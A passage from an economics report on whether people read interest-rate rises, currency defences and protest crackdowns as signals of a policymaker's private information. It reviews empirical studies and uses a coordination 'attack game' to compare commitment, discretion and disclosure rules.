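The recent work therefore makes it more likely that the information effect is real, but its size is still uncertain, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the policy itself. In the attack game, observers see only r and their own signals, but the Fed publishes a statement with each decision and, at some meetings, its economic forecasts. Martinez and Sinclair (2025), in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, argue that these forecasts are a key source of the information in policy surprises. A naive investor, who never wonders why the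 Fed raised rates, can still read its forecast and change his mind about the economy. An information effect that came from the forecasts would therefore not show that anyone had treated the policy as a signal.

### What households make of a rate change

Households may think about interest rates differently from forecasters. Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy According to Households*, surveyed almost 27,000 Americans in November 2024 and about 4,500 of them again three months later. In the second survey, more than 60 per cent said that a rise in the Fed's rate would lead to higher prices, whereas economists usually expect a rise to lower inflation.

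People who expect inflation to rise after a rate increase might be sophisticated observers who reason that the Fed would raise rates only if it saw inflation coming. Grigoli and colleagues therefore asked them to choose their reasons from a list. Most of the answers were about costs, either that firms would pass on their higher borrowing costs or that credit itself would become more expensive. These respondents were naive in the sense used here, because they were thinking about what the policy does and not about why the Fed chose it, even though a sophisticated observer might make the same prediction. Without the follow-up question, readers could easily have mistaken the survey for evidence of an informational effect.

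Another of the survey's results does suggest that people draw inferences. Grigoli and colleagues asked people how they would respond to a rate rise or cut of one, two or five points, with the size and direction chosen at random. People said they would be more likely to ask for a pay rise, look for a better-paid job or work longer hours whether rates went up or down, although the direct effect of a cut should be roughly the opposite of that of a rise. Grigoli and colleagues suggest that people take any change as a sign that the economy has become more uncertain. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not ask people why they would respond this way.

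According to *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026), well over half of households learn about monetary policy from the news media, and only a small minority read what central banks publish. In an experiment the paper cites, people who read a *USA Today* report of a Fed meeting changed their inflation expectations only about half as much as people who read the Fed's own statement. Journalists can do the reasoning for their readers by explaining why the Fed acted, but readers may stay more naive than they need be if the coverage is only about mortgage costs. The χ that a researcher measures in a population may therefore depend partly on its newspapers.

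### Do high interest rates stop speculative attacks?

The attack game predicts that a bank that raises r keeps its peg, whether speculators are naive or sophisticated. Banks that raise rates should therefore keep their pegs more often than banks that don't.

The record does not support this. Kraay (2003), in *Do high interest rates defend currencies during speculative attacks?*, studied a large sample of attacks on the currencies of developed and developing countries. According to Drazen, an earlier version of the paper covered over 300 successful and failed attacks. Kraay found no systematic link between interest rates and the outcome of an attack. In his sample, high rates neither protected currencies nor made devaluation more likely. However, Drazen notes that a similar study by Stefan Hubrich in 2000 did find significant effects of monetary policy.

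Raising rates can reduce the chance of a devaluation even if the two are uncorrelated, because central banks raise rates when they are already in trouble. In a hypothetical example, there are 100 severe attacks and 100 mild ones, and raising rates always lowers the chance of a devaluation by 20 percentage points.

| | Severe attacks | Mild attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that raise rates | 75 | 25 | 100 |
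| Chance that their pegs fall | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Banks that do not | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Chance that their pegs fall | 70% | 30% | 40% |

Every rise in rates helps, yet 40 per cent of the pegs in each group fall. A researcher who could tell severe attacks from mild ones would find the effect, but severity depends in large part on θ, which even the speculators cannot observe precisely.

Kraay's result could also be an average of opposite effects. If speculators take an interest rate rise as a sign of resolve in some countries and of weakness in others, the effects may cancel out across the 300 attacks. The result is therefore compatible with either strong informational effects or none.

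Evidence that high rates had made attacks worse would not show whether speculators read them as a signal, either. High rates add to the government's interest bill and can bankrupt firms and banks with large short-term debts. They may therefore lower θ, whereas in the game θ is fixed before the policymaker acts. A naive speculator who understood this damage would have good reason to attack when the central bank raised rates, without inferring anything about what it knew.

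### Looking beyond the night of the attack

Drazen and Hubrich argue that earlier studies were inconclusive because they looked only at the combined result of several effects. Suppose a rise in interest rates will earn investors an extra 4 per cent over the next year for holding the currency. If nothing else changes, the currency should immediately gain about 4 per cent in value. But if investors also expect it to be worth 3 per cent less in a year, and want an extra 1 per cent for the greater risk, its value will not change. Someone who studied only the exchange rate would conclude that the rise had no effect.

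Drazen and Hubrich therefore separately estimated the effects on future interest rates, expected exchange rates and the risk premium (the extra return investors demand for risk). The direct effect predicts the currency's early gain. But the risk premium also rose, and investors expected a weaker currency a year or more ahead. The direct effect does not easily explain that expectation, because the cost of borrowing overnight today has little bearing on the cost of attacking the currency next year. A naive speculator would have no obvious reason to become more pessimistic about next year, while a sophisticated one might conclude that the bank was in worse shape than he had thought.

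This is probably the best evidence of an informational effect in currency defence, because it concerns a period in which the direct effect should be minimal. But even a naive investor might expect a weaker currency, either because the initial gain may fade once interest rates return to normal or because high rates may damage the economy for more than a year. Lasting economic damage could also explain the higher risk premium, which is harder to attribute to a fading gain.

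### Does heavy security reveal a frightened ruler?

As with a currency defence, the question with repression is whether observers read the policy as a signal. A naive citizen who sees more police on the streets thinks only of the greater risk of arrest. When Lukyanov warns of a "signal of fear", he assumes that citizens also ask what the government knows about its own chances. He writes that Peter Lorentzen "documented" the effect in 2013.

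Lorentzen (2013), in *Regularizing Rioting*, uses a formal model and a close study of China to explain why an authoritarian government might tolerate or even encourage small protests over economic grievances. Without competitive elections or a free press, the government has trouble finding out which groups are dangerously discontented and what its local officials are doing. Protests help it learn both. The article does not measure what citizens learn from their government, which is the subject of Lukyanov's claim, so the "signal of fear" in Lukyanov's paper remains a theoretical possibility.

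Lorentzen's argument also makes the claim harder to test. In his model, protests are most common when discontent is moderate, so an increase in protests need not mean that a regime has become weaker. If protests increased after a government changed its security policy, citizens might have come to think the government was weak, or the government might have become confident enough to allow more protests.

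The political scientist Katerina Tertytchnaya comes closer to separating the direct and informational effects. She found that protesters have more difficulty winning public support when the authorities have refused them permission to demonstrate. Her evidence comes from detailed records of authorised and unauthorised protests in Russia and from a survey experiment.

A refusal makes it riskier to join a protest, but telling an interviewer what one thinks of the protesters does not carry that risk. The loss of support is therefore unlikely to be a direct effect of the refusal, unless people were afraid to admit that they supported an illegal protest. Russians seem to have drawn some conclusion from the refusal. In the terms of the attack game, they may have learned about the other attackers and not about θ, the strength of the regime. For example, they may have decided that the protesters were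 troublemakers, or that respectable citizens do not attend banned rallies.

Crackdowns sometimes increase protest instead of deterring it. Ukrainian police violently broke up a protest in Kyiv on 30 November 2013. The protests then grew much larger, and President Viktor Yanukovych eventually lost power. The crackdown looks like a signal of fear, but people may have joined because the violence outraged them. They may also have decided that the government was more brutal than they had believed, which is an inference about its character, not its strength. Once the crowds had grown, others could join them more safely. People could have protested for any of these reasons without asking what the crackdown implied about Yanukovych's chances.

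Governments also choose which protests to suppress. If they act mainly against those they expect to grow, crackdowns will seem to cause growth that would have happened anyway, just as high interest rates can seem useless because banks in trouble are the ones that use them. Censorship adds another difficulty, because any change in people's behaviour combines three effects. Blocking a website makes it riskier to look for information, which raises the cost r. It may also make people wonder what the government has to hide. Finally, it leaves them knowing less about the government's true strength, which increases the noise σ in their private signals.

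### Why the informational effect is hard to isolate

In all three settings, people sometimes react in ways that a policy's direct effects do not easily explain. Forecasters may raise their growth forecasts after a surprise tightening, investors may become more pessimistic about what a currency will be worth in a year, and Russians may withdraw support from protesters they had no plans to join. Entirely naive observers would probably not react this way. But the reactions have no common direction, since people may take a policy as good news about the economy, bad news about a currency or a reason to distrust protesters.

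In each case, the policymaker also responds to conditions that affect the outcome directly. The Fed raises rates when the economy is strong, central banks do so when their currencies are in danger, and governments send in the police when they expect unrest. Economists usually handle this problem by looking for policy changes that are as good as random, but here this may remove the effect they want to measure. If speculators know that a central bank raised its rate by lottery, they learn nothing from the rise, and only its direct effect remains. If they wrongly believe that the bank chose the rise, they react to both its cost and what it seems to signal, and the researcher measures the two reactions together.

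Nakamura and Steinsson note a similar limit on their results. When the Fed responds to public information in its usual way, it reveals no private information. Estimates of how people react to surprises therefore cannot show how they will react to routine decisions.

Researchers also rarely know θ. Suppose signals are noisy (σ = 1), a central bank raises r to 0.8 and nobody attacks. The data would be the same in either of two cases. In the first, the bank is fairly weak (θ = 0.3) and the speculators are sophisticated, and the informational effect deters the 15 per cent of them who would have attacked if they were naive. In the second, the bank is stronger (θ = 0.6) and the speculators are naive, and the higher cost is enough by itself to deter them.

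The closest field equivalent of the Siena experiment would compare a policy that a government chose with the same policy imposed on it from outside. A country that pegs its currency to the dollar generally has to raise rates when the Fed does, so speculators learn little about its reserves when it follows. They may learn more if its central bank raises rates by the same amount while the Fed does nothing. Citizens likewise have less reason to infer that a government is afraid when it bans all gatherings during an epidemic than when it bans a single march. These comparisons would still be imperfect, because a rise in US rates affects the whole world economy and an epidemic gives people other reasons to stay at home.

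## What follows for policymakers who judge their own commitments

A policymaker who believes her observers are naive considers only a measure's direct effect, so she may overestimate or underestimate its total effect. If she raises r from 0.5 to 0.8 after learning θ, she expects a collapse threshold of 0.2, but with sophisticated observers it may be 0.045 or 0.5. She can avoid this error by finding out how her observers reason, which is difficult, or by making sure they can't infer anything from her choice. The simplest way to prevent such inferences is to choose the policy before she knows θ.

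### Fixing the policy in advance

If a law sets r at 0.8 before anyone knows θ, the naive prediction holds even for sophisticated observers, and the collapse threshold is certain to be 0.2. But the law lowers the policymaker's payoff by 0.045 whatever θ turns out to be, even if her regime is doomed or nobody would have attacked it.

The table compares her payoffs with those under discretion, where she chooses r after learning θ. Signals are noisy (σ = 1). These payoffs, and the averages and thresholds that follow, are this report's own calculations from Lukyanov's formulas.

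| Strength θ | r fixed at 0.8 | Discretion, inactive-policy equilibrium | Discretion, active-policy equilibrium (r₁ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.045 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.255 |
| 0.6 | 0.555 | 0.15 | 0.555 |
| 1.2 | 1.155 | 1.05 | 1.155 |
| 1.9 | 1.855 | 1.9 | 1.8725 |

The fixed policy never does better than the active-policy equilibrium, in which any policymaker can stop every attack by giving up 0.045 in payoff. The fixed policy requires giving up the same amount and still leaves the weaker regimes under attack. Policymakers have reason to commit only if they fear that observers will play the inactive-policy equilibrium instead. Compared with that outcome, the fixed policy raises the policymaker's payoff if θ is between 0.23 and 1.41, and otherwise lowers it by at most 0.045.

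Whether the policymaker gains from this protection depends on what she expects. Suppose that, before she learns θ, she thinks it equally likely to be anything from −2 to 3. Her average payoff is then 0.843 with r fixed at 0.8, 0.825 under discretion in the inactive-policy equilibrium and 0.883 under discretion in the active-policy equilibrium. She should keep her discretion if she thinks the active-policy equilibrium is more than 31 per cent likely. The best level to fix is about 0.69, which is milder than 0.8 because the policy lowers her payoff even when it can do no good. This level gives a threshold of 0.31 and an average payoff of 0.853. Discretion is better than fixing r at this level only if the probability of the active-policy equilibrium is nearly one half or higher.

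A law protects a policymaker only if she cannot easily repeal it. If she learns that θ is 1.9, she would like to cut r to 0.5 and save 0.045, and so would a policymaker whose regime is doomed. If policymakers could do this, observers would see r = 0.8 as a level she had chosen to keep and would ask which policymakers would have kept it, so she would be in the same position as under discretion.

### What the option to raise r is worth

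Angeletos and Pavan compared discretion with a policy fixed at r₀. They proved that the option to raise r can hurt only sufficiently strong policymakers, and they describe this option as a form of insurance across types.

In the example, the insurance causes little loss. If observers expect a rise to 0.8, a policymaker with θ just below 0.5 gains 0.455 from having the option, while a strong one loses at most 0.045, because she could always raise r herself and stop every attack. With uniform errors, this loss disappears once signals are precise enough that σ is 0.5 or less, which is also where Lukyanov's result about harsher policies changes.

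Angeletos and Pavan also considered a policymaker who does not know which equilibrium observers will play. In the best case, observers expect only a tiny rise in the policy, and any regime with θ above 0 can survive with almost no loss. In the worst case, only a strong policymaker can do worse than she would with the policy fixed at r₀. As the errors in observers' signals shrink towards zero, her worst-case payoff approaches the payoff from that fixed policy.

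Their introduction concludes more broadly that a policymaker could prefer commitment only if she expects to be strong. The proofs support this for a commitment to r₀ but do not cover a higher r. For example, a fairly weak policymaker with θ = 0.3 gets 0.105 with r fixed at 0.8, but nothing under discretion in the inactive-policy equilibrium.

The result for r₀ also means that observers may take the decision to give up the option as a sign of confidence, if mainly policymakers who expect to be strong want to do so and they already have some idea of θ when they decide. A commitment is uninformative only if the policymaker made it knowing nothing about θ.

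### Whether it is better not to know

Lukyanov writes that a policymaker may gain by staying uninformed, and presents this as one of the paper's departures from earlier work. But in the paper's game, the policymaker always learns θ before choosing r, so Lukyanov never compares informed and uninformed policymakers.

A policymaker who does not know θ is in the same position as one who commits. Her best policy is about 0.69, with an average payoff of 0.853. Ignorance therefore helps her if observers would otherwise play the inactive-policy equilibrium. On average, it hurts her compared with every active-policy equilibrium in the noisy example, since even the harshest gives about 0.858. Lukyanov analyses these active-policy equilibria, and the paper's claim is weakest for them.

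The case for knowing only a little is stronger. Suppose the policymaker can find out only whether her regime is doomed (θ below 0). If it is, she will not raise r, because doing so would hurt her without saving the regime. So if she raises r even slightly, from 0.5 to 0.51, observers can conclude that θ is above 0. They cannot take the rise as a sign that θ is low, as they might in the inactive-policy equilibrium, because she knows only that it is above 0.

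With noisy signals, this is enough to stop every attack. A regime with θ above 1 would survive even if everyone attacked, so an observer whose signal is above 0.96 stays at home. Without these observers, no regime with θ above 0.65 can fall, so those with signals above 0.28 stay at home too, then those above −0.16, then those above −0.45, and so on until nobody attacks. Every regime with θ above 0 survives, at a cost of 0.00005, and the average payoff rises to 0.900, the highest possible. With precise signals (σ = 0.25), the policymaker would have to raise r to just above two-thirds, at a cost of 0.014.

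A central bank would struggle to convince speculators that it knows so little about its own reserves. It could more plausibly let an outside body choose the policy and tell that body only whether the bank is solvent.

### Committing to an announcement

A policymaker who knows θ can get much the same benefit by promising in advance to announce only part of what she knows. Galvão and Shalders (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, study such promises in a currency attack. The central bank chooses its disclosure rule before it learns the fundamentals, so speculators learn nothing about them from that choice. Under the best rule, the bank sends only two messages, which amount to "attack" and "do not attack".

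Inostroza and Pavan (2025) developed a more general theory in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, applied mainly to bank stress tests. Both papers assume that when people might respond in several ways, they will choose the one worst for the policymaker. The policymaker therefore wants a rule that leaves them only one reasonable response.

The table applies this standard to the running example.

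| What she commits to | Collapse threshold, noisy signals | Collapse threshold, precise signals |
|---|---|---|
| r at 0.5, no announcement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r at 0.8, no announcement | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| r at 0.5, announcing only whether θ is above a set mark | 0 | 0.25 |
| r at 0.5, announcing θ exactly | 1 | 1 |

With noisy signals, the pass mark can be as low as 0, and the announcement then works like the small rise in r described above. With precise signals, the pass mark must be just over 0.25. If it were lower, some observers who heard that the regime had passed could still think an attack would succeed. Announcing θ exactly is the worst choice, because it makes θ common knowledge, and a joint attack can then bring down any regime with θ below 1.

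Inostroza and Pavan explain why a vague announcement works better. After a pass, each observer should be able to predict that the others will stay out, but not whether they do so because they think the regime is invincible or because they expect one another to stay out. A plain pass or fail is enough if the news never changes which observers are more optimistic than others, as is the case with the errors used here. However, the best test does not always pass every regime above a single mark. Failing a few stronger ones can sometimes save more regimes, because it makes it harder for observers to work out θ from a pass.

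A naive observer can also follow such an announcement, because it states what he would otherwise have to infer. But the policymaker must be unable to change the rule once she knows θ. For example, with precise signals and a pass mark of 0.25, a policymaker with θ = 0.2 would strongly prefer to announce a pass.

Galvão and Shalders show that a ban on lying does not solve this problem. Suppose the bank can give any range that contains the true θ, but chooses the range after learning θ. If the range is wide, pessimistic speculators will assume that θ is at the bottom of it. The strongest banks then have to state θ exactly to protect themselves, and speculators attack all the others. In the worst equilibrium, speculators attack wherever a joint attack would be profitable, so the bank might have done better to announce nothing.

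But commitment is not always necessary. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, study a game that unfolds over time. The policymaker stays silent as long as people do what she wants, and releases inconclusive public information only if they start to lose confidence. Following this plan is in her interest at every stage, so she does not need to commit to it in advance. A central bank that can release news during an attack may therefore need less commitment than one that can speak only once.

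### Committing to a rule

Central banks rarely fix an interest rate permanently and more often commit to a rule for how it will respond to events. They still set the rate based on what they know, so people still learn from it, but the rule affects what people learn.

*The Informational Effect of Monetary Policy and the Case for Policy Commitment* (Jia, 2022) analyses this kind of commitment in a model of ordinary monetary policy, with no regime to attack. The central bank sees two kinds of shock that firms do not. One changes the natural rate of interest, and the other raises firms' costs. Firms know that the bank raises rates after either shock and that both push up prices. When rates rise, each firm therefore expects other firms to charge more and raises its own prices. This informational effect offsets part of the fall in inflation that higher rates would otherwise cause.

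A bank with discretion understands this but has to take the way firms read its decisions as given, whereas a bank that commits to a rule before the shocks arrive can change how firms read them. In Jia's calibrated example, each point of output given up lowers inflation by 0.40 points under discretion and by 0.46 points under commitment to the best rule.

In a version with longer-lasting shocks, the best rule raises the rate by 1.06 points for each point of the first kind of shock, but initially by only 0.14 points for each point of the second kind, a rise in costs. Firms that see the rate rise therefore attribute it mainly to the first kind and learn little about higher costs. The bank makes most of its response to higher costs later, once firms have started to expect them.

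Commitment improves the average outcome but not every outcome. In the simpler version, the bank accepts a worse result after the first kind of shock in return for a better one after the second, so it will be tempted to break the rule, just as a strong policymaker would be tempted to repeal a law that kept r at 0.8.

The size of the gain depends on how much people learn from interest rates. Jia's model fits Nakamura and Steinsson's finding that growth forecasts rise after a surprise tightening, but Bauer and Swanson attribute the rise mostly to other news. If Bauer and Swanson are right, a central bank gains less from this kind of commitment. Even if people learn a good deal from rates, they learn about output growth and not inflation, according to the Cleveland Fed's *The Information Effect of Monetary Policy*, so raising rates does not defeat its own purpose.

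### When observers misjudge one another

A commitment that reveals nothing about θ can still fall short of its intended effect if observers misjudge how others will respond to it. Angeletos and Sastry (2019), in *Managing Expectations without Rational Expectations*, study people who hear a policy announcement but doubt that others have heard or understood it. The announcement contains only the policymaker's plan and no news about the economy. She can promise either a policy, such as a subsidy, or a result, such as a level of output.

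In a simplified example of the model, firms decide how much to invest. Output is the average of the subsidy and total investment, and firms that reason correctly invest 1 if the government promises either a subsidy of 1 or output of 1. But each firm wrongly expects the others to invest only 0.5. Feedback is strong if firms care mostly about total output (a weight of 0.8, against 0.2 for the subsidy) and weak if the weights are reversed.

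| | Investment if the government promises a subsidy of 1 | Investment if it promises output of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Weak feedback | 0.95 | 1.4 |

A firm that hears about the subsidy thinks the others will invest too little, so it expects low output and invests too little itself. If it hears about the output target instead, it expects the government to make up for the others with a larger subsidy, so it invests too much. Angeletos and Sastry's main result is that the target causes a smaller error than the subsidy when feedback is strong, and a larger one when feedback is weak.

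*Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* models a central bank that has private information and cannot commit, so society has to penalise it for breaking a rule. In this model, a rule about results works better than a rule about policy if and only if the bank's information is precise enough.

The direct effect in the attack game also depends on this kind of feedback. If a law raises r from 0.5 to 0.8 but each observer thinks the others have not noticed, the collapse threshold falls only to 0.3 with noisy signals and 0.4 with precise ones. The naive prediction of 0.2 is wrong even though nobody infers anything about θ. A policymaker who relies on a fixed measure should therefore publicise it so widely that everyone knows everyone else has heard of it.

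A central bank could instead promise to keep the peg, whatever interest rate that takes. Angeletos and Sastry assume that the policymaker can always deliver the result she promises, but a central bank whose θ is below 0 cannot keep the peg, and speculators do not know whether they are facing such a bank.

### Why trials and past records can mislead

A policymaker who relies on experimental evidence may misjudge the effect of a measure that a government uses at its discretion. Suppose researchers use a public lottery to set r at 0.8 for some regimes and 0.5 for others. Among regimes with θ between 0 and 0.5, 60 per cent survive when r is 0.8 and none survive when r is 0.5. This estimate is correct for a law that sets r at 0.8 for everyone, because observers can infer nothing about a regime from either the lottery or the law. But if a government uses the measure only when it sees fit, observers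 can draw inferences from its choice. Then 91 per cent of these regimes will survive if observers play the active-policy equilibrium, and none will if they play the inactive one.

Records of deliberate choices can mislead in a different way, by making a measure look more effective than it is. Suppose observers play the active-policy equilibrium and θ is equally likely to take any value from −2 to 3. Every regime that raises r survives, compared with only 36 per cent of those that do not, a gap of 64 percentage points. Yet if nobody could raise r, the overall survival rate would fall only from 59 to 50 per cent. The gap overstates the effect because three-quarters of the regimes that raise r would have survived anyway, and most of those that leave it alone are bound to fall.

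Such a comparison also omits any benefit to regimes that leave r unchanged. With precise signals, for example, 30 per cent of observers attack a policymaker with θ = 0.6 if nobody can raise r, but none do in the active-policy equilibrium.

In Jia's model, a rate rise that revealed nothing would reduce inflation more, for the same loss of output, than a deliberate one. A central bank that relied on evidence from such rises would therefore always overestimate its own power. In the attack game, evidence from a lottery may either overstate or understate a policy's effect.

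Researchers would get better evidence from the deliberate choices of policymakers whose strength they can measure later, for example if a central bank eventually publishes its true reserves. They could then compare equally strong regimes with and without the option to raise r. They would still learn only about the equilibria that observers played at the time, and observers might play a different one in the next crisis.

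### Before relying on a commitment

A policymaker judging her own position should start with what she knew when she acted. When Bank Indonesia unexpectedly raised rates in June 2026, it had already seen the rupiah's record lows and the fall in its own reserves. Its decision was therefore not a commitment in the sense used here, however firmly it promised to defend the currency. Investors could draw conclusions from the decision, so the naive formula was not a safe guide to their response.

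The governor should then work out which other banks would have made the same choice. A bank that had given up on its currency would probably not have accepted the harm of higher rates, which makes the rise reassuring. But a bank with ample reserves might have sold dollars and waited for the next scheduled meeting, so the rise could also suggest that reserves were low. The banks that would have raised rates included both determined and worried ones, and the governor had little reason to assume that investors would think only of the determined ones.

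What people would have concluded if she had done nothing also matters. The bank had not raised rates between meetings for eight years, so investors probably did not expect it to and would have learned little if she had waited. After the first rise, they may have started to expect more, and a pause could then have looked like weakness. A policymaker who acts once can therefore make it harder to stop without looking weak.

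The hardest thing to judge is how observers reason. Professional traders are likely to ask why the bank acted, while households with savings in rupiah may think only about what the higher rate will cost or earn them. If both groups could join a run on the currency, the bank has to allow for both ways of reasoning. It cannot find out in advance which equilibrium the traders will play, so it should ask whether it could survive if they ignored the rate rise.
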